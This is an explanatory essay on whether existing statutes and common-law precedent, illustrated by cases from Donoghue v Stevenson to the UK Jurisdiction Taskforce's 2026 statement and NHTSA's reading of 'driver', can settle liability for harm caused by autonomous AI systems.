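# Whether existing statutes and precedents can deal with autonomous systems

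## How statutes and precedents decide a new case

An autonomous system is a machine or program that chooses how to reach a goal without a person directing each step. Examples include self-driving cars, delivery robots, chatbots and AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks with many steps, such as planning and booking a holiday. When one of these systems injures somebody or loses somebody's money, a court may have to decide who pays, usually by applying law written without such systems in mind.

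Many lawyers argue that courts can deal with autonomous systems by reading and extending general statutes and past decisions, without a new body of law. This is the existing-law argument. Critics answer that the method fails where nobody can explain what the system did, where nobody can tie the harm to a particular person's fault, or where every comparison with an older case misleads. The debate is easiest to follow in England and Wales, where a group of senior lawyers set out the existing-law argument at length in July 2026. The United States, Australia and other countries inherited the English method of deciding cases and still use it in outline.

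### Statute, common law and precedent

English law consists mainly of statutes and common law. Parliament passes statutes, and their wording stays the same until Parliament changes it. Judges make the common law by deciding disputes one at a time and giving reasons that later judges rely on. For example, judges, not Parliament, made the general rule that a careless driver must compensate a pedestrian he hits. A statute overrides any common-law rule that conflicts with it.

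A precedent is a past court decision whose reasons bind or guide later courts in similar cases. Whether it binds or only guides depends mostly on the courts' ranks, which Lord Neuberger, then president of the UK Supreme Court, the country's highest court, set out in *Willers v Joyce* (2016). The Court of Appeal must accept the Supreme Court's rulings on points of law, High Court judges must accept the rulings of both, and the circuit judges below them must accept the rulings of all three. Lord Neuberger wrote that the law would become anarchic if lower courts did not have to accept the rulings of higher ones. The Court of Appeal must also follow its own past rulings, with narrow exceptions. The House of Lords announced in 1966 that it could depart from its own past rulings, and the Supreme Court, which replaced it, has the same freedom but uses it sparingly.

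*Willers* itself shows how hard the rule can bite. A House of Lords ruling from 2000 required the trial judge to strike out the claim. A newer ruling of the Privy Council, a London court that hears final appeals from some Commonwealth countries and overseas territories, pointed the other way. Much the same judges sit on the Privy Council and the Supreme Court. But the Privy Council is not a UK court, and its decisions persuade English judges without binding them. The trial judge therefore struck the claim out, and Lord Neuberger held that a judge in her position has no choice unless the Privy Council has expressly directed English courts to follow it. (The Supreme Court did have a choice, and in a companion judgment it let the claim go ahead.)

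A judge can follow an earlier decision, applying its rule because the facts match in the respects that mattered. She can distinguish it, leaving the old rule in place but finding that a difference in the facts takes the new case outside it. Or she can extend it to facts it did not cover, because the reason for the old result also holds for the new case. Extension is a form of analogy, which means treating a new case like an old one because they share the features that justified the old result.

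### How a rule outgrew its facts

The standard example is the House of Lords' decision in *Donoghue v. Stevenson* (1932). Mrs Donoghue said that in August 1928 a friend bought her a ginger beer in a dark glass bottle at a café in Paisley, Scotland. She said she had drunk some of it when her friend poured out the rest and a decomposing snail floated out, and that she fell ill. Her friend had bought the drink, so Mrs Donoghue had no contract with anyone, and she sued the manufacturer, David Stevenson, for £500.

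Before any court had decided whether there really was a snail, Stevenson's lawyers argued that he owed Donoghue nothing even if everything she said was true. They said a manufacturer had no duty to a consumer with whom he had no contract, unless the article was dangerous in itself, like a loaded gun, or he knew of the danger. The Scottish appeal court agreed. It had recently dismissed a claim over a mouse in a ginger beer bottle, and one of its judges said the only difference between the cases was the animal.

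The House of Lords found for Mrs Donoghue by three votes to two. Lord Atkin's opinion is the one lawyers remember, and his reasoning matters as much as his conclusion. He began with the many situations in which courts had already found a duty of care, and argued that they must have something in common. That common element was what lawyers now call the neighbour principle, which requires you to take reasonable care not to injure people whom your act affects so closely and directly that you ought to have them in mind.

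Atkin then distinguished the decisions on the other side one by one. The most awkward was *Winterbottom v Wright* (1842), in which a coachman thrown from a defective mail coach lost his claim against the man who had contracted to keep it in repair. Atkin answered that the coachman had relied only on a contract to which he was not a party, so the court had never ruled on whether a duty of care existed apart from the contract.

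After dealing with the old cases, Atkin stated a rule no wider than the new case required. A manufacturer owes consumers reasonable care if he sells products meant to reach consumers in the condition in which they left him, with no reasonable possibility of inspection on the way, and he knows that carelessness in making them will result in injury.

The two dissenters read the same old reports and reached the opposite conclusion. Lord Tomlin pointed out that the coachman's pleading did expressly allege negligence. Lord Buckmaster accepted that common-law principles can apply to conditions nobody contemplated when judges laid them down, but denied that judges may add to those principles because a deserving claimant falls outside them. He asked, "If one step, why not fifty?", and saw no reason why a manufacturer of ginger beer would owe this duty but the builder of a house would not.

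Buckmaster was at least right that the rule would spread beyond the drinks trade. Within four years, the Privy Council applied it to underwear in *Grant v Australian Knitting Mills Limited* (1935). Grant, an Adelaide doctor, had put on new woollen underpants one morning in 1931, and by evening his ankles itched. The dermatitis that followed kept him in bed for 17 weeks. The trial judge blamed sulphites, chemicals that careless manufacture had left in the wool.

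The manufacturer's barrister tried to distinguish *Donoghue*. He argued that ginger beer is swallowed but underpants are only worn, and that Stevenson had sealed his bottles, whereas the underpants came in paper packets that any shopkeeper would open. He also warned that if courts extended *Donoghue* at all, the maker of a ship's rudder might one day have to pay for a wrecked liner. The judges held that neither difference mattered, because the garment had reached Dr Grant with the same hidden defect it had when it left the factory. They did not decide whether the rudder maker would be liable.

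The barrister called this an extension of *Donoghue*, while the judges said that the case came within its principle. Both descriptions fit, and much of the argument over autonomous systems is about the difference between them. A court that treats software like the bottle of ginger beer in *Donoghue* can present the result as existing law, while a critic can call it new law made after the event.

Dr Grant also won against the shop, under a statute. South Australia's Sale of Goods Act 1895 required goods to be reasonably fit for a "particular purpose" that the buyer had made known to the seller. The judges held that a man who buys underpants makes a particular purpose known by implication, since people ordinarily buy them only to wear. General words have clear cases, but also borderline ones that their authors did not settle, a feature legal philosophers call open texture. Courts settle the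 borderline cases as they arise, and each reading becomes a precedent.

### What a claimant in negligence must prove

Negligence is liability for harm done through carelessness. It is part of tort, the law of civil wrongs other than breaches of contract. A claimant must prove duty, breach, causation and foreseeable loss.

The defendant must have owed the claimant a duty of care, and courts look to earlier cases to decide whether one existed. In *Robinson v Chief Constable of West Yorkshire* (2018), police officers knocked over a passer-by while arresting a suspect. The Supreme Court held that the police, like anyone else, must avoid causing foreseeable personal injury by a positive act, according to the claimant's barristers in 1 Crown Office Row's *Duncan Fairgrieve appears in the Supreme Court for the claimant* (2018). Where no settled category fits, judges should develop the law "incrementally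 and by analogy" with decided cases, according to a passage from *Robinson* quoted by barristers in 6KBW College Hill's *Caparo resisted*.

Breach means taking less care than a reasonable person would have taken in the defendant's place. If an accident happens even though everybody takes proper care, nobody is negligent.

To decide causation, courts ordinarily ask whether the harm would have happened without the defendant's fault (the but-for test). A speeding driver is not liable for a collision that would have happened even at the lawful speed.

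The claimant must also have suffered actual loss, so nobody has a claim against a careless driver who hits nothing. The loss must be of a foreseeable kind, meaning one that a reasonable person in the defendant's place could have expected.

The claimant must prove her case on the balance of probabilities, which means showing that it is more likely than not. Criminal courts require much stronger proof. *Grant* illustrates the civil standard. Washing had made it impossible to measure how much sulphite the underpants had contained when new. The manufacturer had treated more than 4.7 million garments by a similar process, and its secretary could recall no complaints. Dr Grant still won, because the rash had started where the cuffs pressed on his skin, within hours of his first wearing them, and no other explanation was convincing. He did not have to identify the careless worker, since the Privy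 Council was willing to infer carelessness from the defect and the surrounding circumstances.

### Liability without carelessness, and liability for others

Strict liability is liability for harm without proof of fault. The Adelaide shopkeeper was strictly liable and had to pay despite having no reason to suspect the sulphites.

Product liability is the law on harm from defective products. It includes both ordinary negligence, as in *Donoghue*, and strict liability. Under the strict liability rules in the UK's Consumer Protection Act 1987, an injured person must show that a product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but not that anyone was careless.

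Vicarious liability is one person's liability for another's wrong. The usual example is an employer who has to pay for an employee's carelessness at work. Vicarious liability requires two legal persons, the wrongdoer and the one who answers for the wrong. A legal person can hold rights and duties, and can sue and be sued. Humans and companies are legal persons, but AI systems are not.

### What makes a system autonomous

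The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce (UKJT) issued a Legal Statement on 7 July 2026 about who is liable when AI causes harm, and concluded that existing English law can largely cope (Fountain Court Chambers, *Jacob Turner co-authors UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Legal Statement on AI Harms*, 2026). The Ministry of Justice supports the UKJT, and Sir Geoffrey Vos, the judge who heads civil justice in England and Wales, chairs it. The Legal Statement is not itself law, but the law firm Mishcon de Reya expects courts to consider it and find it persuasive (*AI and liability*, 2026).

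The UKJT defines AI as "a technology that is autonomous". According to the summary in SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* (2026), three features of AI create legal uncertainty. The relationship between the system's inputs and outputs is unpredictable. Its reasoning is opaque, so it is hard to find out why it produced a given output. The user also has limited control over that output.

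Older software mostly lacks these features. In a program that sorts parcels by postcode, for example, somebody wrote the rule that sends each postcode to its conveyor belt. The same label always goes to the same belt, and if a parcel ends up in the wrong town, an engineer can look for the faulty line of code. *AI and the Law* (2025), a discussion paper from the Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, contrasts rule-based systems with machine learning, the technique behind nearly all current AI. Developers supply the rules for a rule-based system, whereas a machine-learning model forms its own way of working from large amounts of data, and even the people who built it have trouble discovering why it gives the answers it does.

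A system can be unpredictable without being faulty. The Law Commission's example is AlphaGo, a program that played the board game Go against professionals. In one match it made a move that nobody had taught it and that expert observers thought unwise, but the move later helped it win. A delivery company might buy a system because it can find routes the company's planners would not have thought of, but the same ability can produce a route they would not have allowed.

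The UKJT bases its definition on these features rather than on any particular technique, so the definition should still apply after the technology changes. But all three features come in degrees, which makes some systems hard to classify. Engineers can struggle to understand a very large rule-based program they built themselves, and a user can steer a chatbot to some extent. For most purposes this uncertainty matters little, because a court will ask what the system did and who could have foreseen or prevented it, whatever the system is called.

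Such a system usually involves several companies. A small number of developers build foundation models, which are large general-purpose models that others train further and adapt. An application developer turns one of these into a product for a particular job, and a hosting provider may supply the computers it runs on. Finally, the deployer, a person or company, puts the system to work. Contracts between these businesses divide most of the risk among them, as SCL notes. A stranger injured by the system gets no direct help from these contracts and is in much the same position as Mrs Donoghue in the café.

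### The delivery robot case

In an invented example, a courier firm delivers parcels with a small wheeled robot. A driving model supplied by another company, the developer, steers it. The robot leaves the pavement and hits a cyclist in the road, injuring her. Nobody at either company told it to leave the pavement. Its records show that the road was quicker, but nobody can say why the model took the road this time.

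Parts of the cyclist's claim against the courier firm look easy to prove. She was injured, and a reasonable firm could foresee that a robot in traffic might hit someone. For the duty of care, the nearest settled category is the one in *Robinson*, since sending a robot onto a public street is a positive act. Breach is harder to prove because she must identify a precaution that a careful firm would have taken and this firm did not. Until she does, she will also struggle to prove causation, which depends on whether the accident would have happened without the firm's fault.

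If the cyclist sued the developer, her lawyers would rely on *Donoghue*, presenting the driving model as a product with a hidden defect and the cyclist as someone its makers should have had in mind. The developer's lawyers would distinguish the case on two grounds. The cyclist was not a consumer, and the manufacturer's duty in *Donoghue* depended on nobody having a reasonable chance to examine the product before it reached the consumer, whereas the courier firm could have tested the robot for months. They could cite Lord Macmillan, who voted for Mrs Donoghue but thought that a manufacturer's responsibility might well end where somebody in between has the means and opportunity to examine the goods. The cyclist has a fair reply. Months of trials in which the robot keeps to the pavement are poor evidence of whether it will one day leave it, and the courier firm may have been no better placed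 to find the defect than the café owner was to see the snail in a dark glass bottle of ginger beer.

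## The argument that existing law is enough

The cyclist and the developer in the delivery robot case could argue their dispute without any statute about robots. Both would cite *Donoghue*, and a judge would decide which of them had read it correctly. Defenders of the existing-law argument expect most disputes over autonomous systems to go this way. Their argument has five premises:

1. General legal words cover acts that people do through machines.
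2. Where no rule fits, courts can extend one by analogy.
3. A person or company stands behind every system and can answer for it.
4. Courts already solve problems of hidden causes and unseen states of mind.
5. Judges who decide real cases make fewer mistakes than legislators who try to forecast technology.

The list combines the views of several writers, who give the premises different weight.

### The law of the horse

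The argument is older than today's AI. In 1996 Frank Easterbrook, a US federal appeals judge, spoke at a University of Chicago conference on the law of cyberspace. He compared cyberspace law to "the law of the horse", a course that a former dean of the Chicago law school had been proud not to offer.

Courts have decided many cases about horses, including disputes over sales, kicks, veterinary care, racing licences and prizes at horse shows. Easterbrook thought that a course collecting these cases would be shallow, and that students would understand them better by studying property, contract and tort. He took the same view of computer networks. He also thought that lawyers' predictions about new technology were likely to be wrong, which was a reason not to write special rules for it. He did want some changes, including clearer rules and new property rights online, so that people could strike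 their own bargains.

Lawrence Lessig, then a law professor at Harvard, replied in *The Law of the Horse* (1999). He accepted that a law course should teach something general and argued that a course on the internet would. Law constrains people, but so do social norms, prices and what Lessig called architecture, the physical or technical set-up that makes some acts easy and others hard. Online, the architecture is software, and its designers can change it.

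One of Lessig's examples was pornography. A law against selling it to children works fairly well in a shop, because the shopkeeper can see that a customer is twelve. The law still applied online, but it protected children much less, because website operators in the 1990s could not see who was requesting a page. He proposed that lawmakers influence the software, for example by encouraging systems that let websites check visitors' ages.

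Easterbrook and Lessig were partly answering different questions. Easterbrook asked whether general rules cover a new technology, and Lessig asked whether those rules still have the same effect when applied to it. For example, the duty to take reasonable care covers a delivery robot as well as a human courier, but a courier who swerves into the road can tell the court why, whereas nobody can get that explanation from the robot.

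### The five premises

*Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson 2026) argues that most legal rules define a wrong by the harm and the wrongdoer's fault, whichever tool was used. Dickinson, a law professor at the University of Nebraska, tests this on defamation, the wrong of publishing a false statement that damages somebody's reputation. ChatGPT once falsely stated that Brian Hood, an Australian mayor, had gone to prison for bribery, and no human wrote that statement. Following Eugene Volokh, another law professor, Dickinson replies that defamation requires publication and fault but has never required a human author. One precedent he cites is a 1983 Georgia decision in which a telephone company faced liability for libel after its directory printed a car repair shop's slogan, "Get it in gear", as "Get it in rear". On this view, a company that learns its chatbot is defaming somebody and lets it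 continue could also face liability.

The UKJT also thinks that settled legal principles apply to most harms from AI, even though the facts are new. In its consultation, it described areas of true legal novelty as rare, according to SCL's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce launches consultation on liability for AI harms* (2026).

For the remaining areas, defenders rely on analogy. An autonomous system's unexpected act might seem to break the link between a company's carelessness and the victim's injury, as a stranger's free decision sometimes does. The UKJT compares the system to a child, according to Deka Chambers' *You could be liable for not using AI* (2026). Courts do not usually treat a child's act, even a deliberate one, as breaking the link between an adult's carelessness and the harm. For example, an adult who leaves a loaded air rifle within a child's reach cannot expect to escape liability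 by pointing out that the child chose to fire it.

Claimants do not always win when they ask a court to extend an old rule. American courts spent years working out how the old wrong of interfering with somebody's goods applied to computer networks. In *Intel Corp. v. Hamidi* (2003), the California Supreme Court refused to apply it to a former employee who had sent critical emails to many of Intel's staff. Defenders of existing law think a reasoned refusal also shows the method working, since later litigants can learn from it where the rule stops.

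The third premise is that somebody can always answer for the system. An AI system has no legal personality and so cannot itself be liable, which the law firm Pinsent Masons (2026) describes as the UKJT's starting point. Defenders conclude from this that the court should look for the humans and companies involved, though critics often present it as a problem. In the delivery robot case, those are the developer and the courier firm. The cyclist has no contract with either, and the UKJT expects people in her position to rely mainly on negligence.

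Herbosch, who teaches law at KU Leuven in Belgium, argues in *Liability for AI Agents* (2025) that the law can treat an autonomous system as a tool. Some scholars would instead make the system a legal person. Herbosch doubts that this is worth the trouble, because lawmakers would then have to define the system's legal capacity, give it property from which to pay damages, and appoint a human to represent it.

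Courts have long decided cases in which nobody saw what went wrong. Dr Grant won his case about the underpants without identifying the careless worker. Patients sue doctors even when nobody can be sure that better treatment would have cured them. Mishcon de Reya reports that the UKJT, in its draft statement, said the problems AI's opacity creates for proving causation were "neither more severe nor different in kind" than those courts already handle.

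Many laws also have a mental element, meaning that someone is liable or guilty only if they knew, intended or risked certain things. Judges infer what people knew from what they did, wrote and had in front of them, and defenders of existing law see no reason for judges to stop doing so when a machine was involved. Deceit, for example, requires a human who knew that a statement was false or did not care whether it was true. According to A&O Shearman's *AI liability*, the UKJT does not think that this human must have reviewed each thing a chatbot wrote. Sufficient involvement in setting the chatbot's aims or limits, or in deploying it, could meet the requirement.

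The last premise compares judges with legislators. A judge decides after the event, with the facts in evidence and a lawyer on each side who is paid to find the weak points in the other's case. Her decision covers little more than the dispute requires. A legislator who writes a rule in advance has to guess how the technology will develop, and Dickinson thinks such guesses tend to produce statutes that become outdated and favour large companies.

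General standards can also adapt to new technology without amendment. The UKJT's example, which A&O Shearman repeat, is a radiologist who misses a cancer that an AI system could have detected. Years ago no reasonable radiologist would have used such a system, but once competent radiologists routinely use one, failing to do so may be negligent.

### The history of elevator law

Dickinson argues that societies respond to a new technology with wonder, then fear, then legislation, and he traces the pattern from the printing press to comic books. His chapter on elevators offers the most useful comparison for autonomous systems, because elevators did injure people and courts had to decide who should pay.

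In 1854 Elisha Otis stood on a raised platform in New York's Crystal Palace and had an assistant cut the rope. His new safety brake stopped the platform after a few inches. The public was still wary. In 1857 the city's Haughwout department store became the first to install a passenger elevator, but customers refused to use it and the store took it out.

When elevator accidents reached the courts, judges mostly applied the ordinary law of negligence. By 1896 there were enough cases for James Avery Webb to publish a treatise on elevator law, and a second edition had appeared by 1905. Its rules would be familiar to modern lawyers. Elevators had to be reasonably safe, and defendants could cite trade custom as evidence of care but not as a complete defense.

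Legislators meanwhile passed detailed statutes, some of them odd. Many states barred anyone under 18 from operating an elevator faster than 200 feet a minute, which is slower than walking pace. Minnesota required operators to be licensed, but only in cities with more than 50,000 people. New York banned women from the job before 7 a.m., supposedly for their health, but women complained that the real purpose was to give the work to men.

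Dickinson treats all this as a warning against writing special laws for AI, but his own footnotes cite two cases in which the general law gave the claimant nothing. In New York in 1880, somebody who had fallen down an elevator shaft lost because no evidence showed how the door had come to be open. In Wisconsin in 1895, a claim against an elevator's manufacturer failed because the claimant had no contract with it, a defence that *Donoghue* later removed in Britain. Another footnote mentions statutes that required safety clutches and automatic doors, and automatic doors seem a sensible way to stop people falling down open shafts.

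The chapter has no accident figures from before and after the statutes, so it cannot show whether judges or legislators did more for passengers. Dickinson's main worry, though, is that industries will shape such statutes to suit themselves and that the statutes will lock in old designs. His history does support the more modest point that courts could apply general rules to a frightening new machine without waiting for a legislature.

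### What the UKJT concluded

The most authoritative defence of existing law for AI is the UKJT's Legal Statement, *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, which Lavy, Munden and colleagues drafted with help from a wider group of experts. It covers only harm that nobody caused deliberately, and only private law, which governs claims between people and companies. Whittaker (2026), in *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?*, reports that it leaves out data protection, competition law, intellectual property and the use of AI by public authorities. The general argument that existing law is enough also covers criminal law, which the Statement does not address.

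Within those limits, the UKJT sees no conceptual reason why negligence cannot apply to harm from AI, and adds that "in many cases" there is no practical difficulty either. It points out that English law has "frequently accommodated novel and disruptive technological developments", in a passage that the law firm Wiggin quotes.

The UKJT's claim covers only "many cases", and it admits some exceptions. A&O Shearman report that courts may find it hard to hold AI providers liable for highly autonomous systems unless tort law develops further. The strict liability rules in the Consumer Protection Act 1987 probably do not cover software supplied on its own. Whittaker writes that this gap may need legislation, and the Law Commission has announced a review of the Act.

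The Legal Statement is not binding, but English judges have adopted earlier UKJT statements on cryptoassets and smart contracts (contracts that software carries out automatically), according to Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified?* (2026). In *AA v Persons Unknown* (2019), for instance, an insurer tried to recover bitcoin it had paid to hackers as a ransom, and the High Court judge adopted the UKJT's reasoning that bitcoin counts as property.

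The Legal Statement on AI will be harder to use in this way. A judge who accepts that bitcoin is property can apply that answer at once, but one who accepts that negligence law can adapt to AI must still decide whether the courier firm was careless. The UKJT also has few decisions to go on, because hardly any AI liability cases have reached the courts. Its optimism deserves some caution too because, as Fountain Court Chambers explain, its official task includes promoting the use of English law for new technology. That does not make its analysis wrong, but a body with this task is unlikely to say that English law cannot cope.

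### The case for the whole

Cuéllar (2019), in *A Common Law for the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, called the common law a "backstop" that already regulates AI. Cuéllar, then a justice of the California Supreme Court, thought that even well-informed people tend to overlook this because they count only statutes and agency rules as regulation. For example, a courier firm owes cyclists a duty of care from the day it sends out its first robot. A new statute might take years, if it passes at all. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a directive on AI liability that would have made it easier for victims to prove causation, but the EU later abandoned it.

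Cuéllar expected the law to develop through incremental adjudication, with each case settling a little more about who owes what to whom. Courts might first decide whether a driver was reasonable to rely on a car's autopilot, and later whether a hospital was reasonable to delegate a safety decision to a neural network. New statutes need not displace this process. He pointed to a federal bill on self-driving cars that expressly preserved liability under state common law, which would have left much for judges to decide.

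However, Cuéllar thought courts could apply tort law to decisions made with AI only if those decisions could be explained to some degree. A court cannot judge whether somebody acted reasonably unless it can find out enough about how the decision was made. His support for the common law therefore depends on engineering as well as law, because developers have to build systems that people can question.

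A separate regime for AI would create its own problems. Suppose a delivery robot hits one cyclist and a human courier on a cargo bike hits another, causing the same injuries. If only the first cyclist can recover without proving fault, that difference needs a justification. Henderson (2026), in *Rethinking Robot Liability*, argues that no current theory of tort law could provide one. He objects that scholars who want strict liability for all harm from AI are grouping together very different risks. An AI-enabled treadmill is less dangerous than an AI demolition robot, and negligence law can take account of that.

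Defenders of existing law can also argue that judges' mistakes are easier to correct than Parliament's. If a trial judge misjudges a case about a robot, the loser can appeal, and later courts can distinguish or overrule the decision. A badly drafted statute stays in force until Parliament finds time to amend it.

Much of this argument is for starting with existing law, and that is hard to dispute, since nobody has proposed repealing negligence law for robots. People disagree about how much the law will then have to change and who should change it.

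### Three versions of the claim

"Existing law is enough" can mean at least three things, and writers on both sides move between them.

The strongest version of the argument is that the law needs no change. Dickinson comes closest to this view, though he allows for legal change that is "rare, modest, and general". His first option when nobody can prove fault is to leave the law as it is. The cyclist would then lose if she could not show that either company had been careless, and she would have to rely on her own insurance. Dickinson thinks insurance is the more efficient way to deal with such losses.

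But Dickinson also lists strict liability for physical injuries caused by AI systems as an option. He presents it as something the common law already offers, because judges have long applied strict liability to some defective products. If a court adopted it for all AI systems, developers would have to pay in many cases where they now pay nothing. That would change the law far more than most statutes on the subject would, and he can call it existing law only because judges would be making the change. His real objection is to legislation written for particular technologies.

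A more moderate version of the argument is that existing law is enough with targeted adjustments. Herbosch is its clearest defender. He thinks developers are best placed to prevent harm from their AI agents and so should usually be strictly liable for it, but he finds that American law does not achieve this. Under American product liability law, companies are strictly liable for manufacturing defects, where something went wrong in making the product. For design defects, where the product was made as planned but the plan was bad, the injured person generally has to show that the company could reasonably have made the product safer. A harmful output from an AI agent usually counts as a design defect, even when the cause was poor training data.

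Herbosch would reclassify bad training data as a manufacturing defect. If bad data made the robot leave the pavement, the developer would have to pay the cyclist, however careful the developer had been. He would also extend a rule from medical cases. Under that rule, a claimant who cannot prove that carelessness caused her injury receives damages in proportion to the chance that it did. If she lost $100,000 and the chance was 40 per cent, she would get $40,000. For systems that benefit many people besides their owners, such as self-driving cars, he suggests compulsory insurance so that the public shares the cost.

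Courts could perhaps make the first two of these changes themselves, but compulsory insurance would need a statute. Henderson likewise accepts legislation for AI activities that could cause a catastrophe. Both writers defend existing law as the main structure without claiming that judges can make every necessary change.

The most cautious version of the argument is that existing law is enough for present systems. Herbosch limits his article to existing and foreseeable AI, which he describes as able to perform specific tasks but lacking general intelligence. In *How Existing Liability Frameworks Can Handle Agentic AI Harms* (2025), he writes that existing regimes should govern AI agents "for now" and that rapid progress may make deeper reform necessary. The UKJT's remark about highly autonomous systems suggests a similar limit.

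This version of the argument has to be checked again as the systems change. *Acting with AI* (2026), which appeared half a year after Herbosch's second article, described personal agents that run on a schedule, remember earlier sessions and send messages on their users' behalf. The operators of one social platform for agents claimed more than a million registered accounts. An argument that was sound for a chatbot answering one question at a time may not hold for these agents.

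Critics often attack the boldest version of the argument, that the law can stay as it is, when the defenders they have in mind hold the moderate version, which allows adjustments. *Acting with AI* argues, for example, that tort law "will struggle to parse" the long, branching and partly opaque chains of events that agents create. This is a serious objection to leaving the law unchanged, but not to Herbosch's position. Herbosch agrees that victims will find causation hard to prove and proposes adjustments for that reason. The full title of *Acting with AI* calls its own solution a framework for "agentic tort liability", so it too would work within tort law.

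Defenders can be just as careless in describing their opponents. Herbosch argues against scholars who think AI needs an entirely new legal framework. He lists Renee Henson among those who want a special regime, but she proposes extending the existing strict liability rule for abnormally dangerous activities to AI, which is the kind of extension by analogy that defenders recommend. Dickinson cites an article by David Vladeck for the view that established product liability principles suit autonomous machines, while Herbosch cites the same article among proposals to give AI systems legal personality.

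To defeat the moderate version, a critic has to show that the law needs a change that courts cannot make by their ordinary methods, or will make too late, and that a few narrow statutes would not fill the gap. Finding a case in which today's rules leave a victim uncompensated is not enough. Defenders, in turn, have to limit what they call an adjustment. If every change qualifies, however large and whoever makes it, no evidence could count against their view.

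## Reading statutes written for people to cover machines

The first premise of the existing-law argument is that general legal words cover acts that people do through machines. This premise is easiest to accept for judge-made law, because judges can widen their own rules, as the majority did in *Donoghue*. But judges cannot rewrite a statute, so if Parliament or Congress chose a word that covers only humans, a court cannot extend it to machines until the legislature changes it.

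### No vehicles in the park

Legal philosophers usually discuss the problem through an invented rule that bans vehicles from a public park. H. L. A. Hart and Lon Fuller argued about the rule in the *Harvard Law Review* in 1958, and *An experimental guide to vehicles in the park* (Struchiner, Hannikainen and de Almeida, 2020) retells their exchange. Hart thought that the rule had a core of settled meaning, which included ordinary cars. Nobody needs to ask why the park has the rule to know that it bans them. The word "vehicle" does not settle whether the rule also bans bicycles, roller skates and toy cars.

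Hart took the term "open texture" for this feature of language from the philosopher Friedrich Waismann. A word can have open texture even if nobody has yet met a doubtful case. For about a century, only people drove cars, so nobody had to decide whether "driver" meant a person or whatever was doing the driving.

Fuller replied with the example of local patriots who want to mount a working truck from the Second World War on a pedestal in the park as a memorial. A truck is as clearly a vehicle as a car is, but Fuller thought it obvious that the rule did not forbid the memorial. People can see this only because they have some idea of what the rule is for. If it is meant to protect visitors from being run over, a truck on a pedestal does not endanger them. Fuller concluded that purpose matters even in Hart's clear cases, where we overlook it because the word and the purpose lead to the same result.

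Suppose the delivery robot takes a short cut through this park. One dictionary defines a vehicle as a means of carrying or transporting something, which easily covers the robot. Reading the rule by its purpose is harder, because a judge must first decide what that purpose is. A quiet electric robot might be acceptable if the rule is meant to keep the park peaceful, but not if the rule is meant to protect toddlers.

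Defenders of ordinary meaning argue that people can plan around a statute's words but not around a judge's later view of their purpose. Legislators who disagree about aims can also still vote for the same text. The philosopher Frederick Schauer adds that judges who stick to the text may make fewer mistakes overall than judges who look for the best result in each case, because the best result is hard to find. But words chosen for familiar situations can produce silly results in new ones.

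English judges consider both a statute's words and its purpose, and they sometimes go well beyond the literal words. In 1990 Parliament regulated research on human embryos and defined an embryo as one "where fertilisation is complete". Scientists then found a way to create embryos by cloning, which involves no fertilisation. In *R (Quintavalle) v Secretary of State for Health* (2003), the House of Lords held that the Act covered cloned embryos too. Parliament had meant to regulate live human embryos outside the body, and had mentioned fertilisation only because it knew of no other way to make one. But Lord Bingham gave an example of the limit to this approach. An old Act about dogs could apply to an animal that people only later came to regard as a dog, but never to a cat.

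### Robot dogs and canoes

Struchiner and colleagues tested something close to Lord Bingham's example. They told 272 volunteers about a restaurant owner who had banned dogs after one ran around barking and annoyed the customers. Each then judged four of eight incidents. Almost all (96 per cent) said that a badly behaved dog broke the rule, and 90 per cent said the same of a quiet dog that looked like a teddy bear. The volunteers agreed that a robot dog looked and behaved like a dog, and thought it bothered customers nearly as much as the badly behaved one. Even so, only 27 per cent said it broke the rule, hardly more than the 23 per cent who said so about a cat.

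In a second study, 200 volunteers judged four rules, including "no shoes in the house" and the rule about vehicles. Trying on brand-new shoes indoors breaks the words of the shoe rule but does not dirty the floor, while walking in with muddy bare feet dirties the floor but obeys the words. Across the four rules, the estimated chance that people would see a violation was 62 per cent when an act broke only the words and 22 per cent when it defeated only the purpose. The vehicle rule was the one exception, probably because the volunteers did not think the toy car was a car.

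These results favour Hart, but a later study with 364 people complicates them. When the researchers asked only whether someone had broken the rule, or added a question about its wording, people treated the two kinds of case alike, with average ratings of 3.46 and 3.54 on a seven-point scale. When the researchers also asked whether the person was morally to blame, the rating for breaking only the words rose to 4.58, while the other hardly changed. People who could express blame separately seem to have given a more literal answer about the rule. A judge who writes "I have sympathy for the claimant, but the words are clear" may be doing much the same.

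The volunteers came through social media and judged everyday rules as well as legal ones, so these figures do not predict what a court would do. In *Testing Ordinary Meaning*, Tobia (2020) asked 96 American judges, 232 law students and 201 members of the public whether each of 25 things was a vehicle. Legal training made little difference to the answers, and about half of each group said that a canoe was a vehicle.

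Tobia also tested two tools that American judges use to find ordinary meaning. He gave some participants a dictionary definition of "vehicle" and others data on how news articles use the word. Both groups saw an invented word, "ailac", in place of "vehicle", so that they had to rely on the tool. Nearly every judge with the dictionary counted aeroplanes, bicycles and canoes as ailacs, while almost none of those with the news data did. All the judges who saw the real word called a bus a vehicle, but only 68 per cent of those with the news data called it an ailac.

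A judge who relied on one tool alone would typically reach the wrong answer in a fifth to a third of cases, depending on how Tobia defined ordinary meaning. He does not present this as the error rate of real courts, where judges also know the word and can read the rest of the statute. The tools differ because journalists mostly write about typical vehicles, such as cars, while dictionary editors try to cover every use. A new machine is rarely a typical example of anything, so the choice of tool, rather than ordinary meaning, may decide the case. Even people using a dictionary were divided over whether a drone, the item on Tobia's list closest to a delivery robot, was a vehicle.

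### "Driver"

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) sets the safety standards that manufacturers of new cars must meet in the United States. In November 2015, Google asked NHTSA how the standards applied to a planned car with no steering wheel or pedals. Many of the standards mention the driver, whom NHTSA's regulations define as "the occupant of a motor vehicle seated immediately behind the steering control system".

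Google suggested several ways NHTSA could interpret the requirements. The agency could ignore those about the driver, since the car had none, or treat the self-driving system as the driver. For some requirements, it could instead treat the front left seat as the driver's seat, even though the person in it could not drive the car.

NHTSA (2016) treated the self-driving system as the vehicle's driver. Nobody in the car could steer, so the agency identified the driver as "whatever (as opposed to whoever)" was driving. This was a bold reading, because the regulation defines a driver as a seated occupant, which a computer is not. In the same letter, NHTSA wrote that an interpretation may not change the clear language of a regulation, and said it would consider updating the definition.

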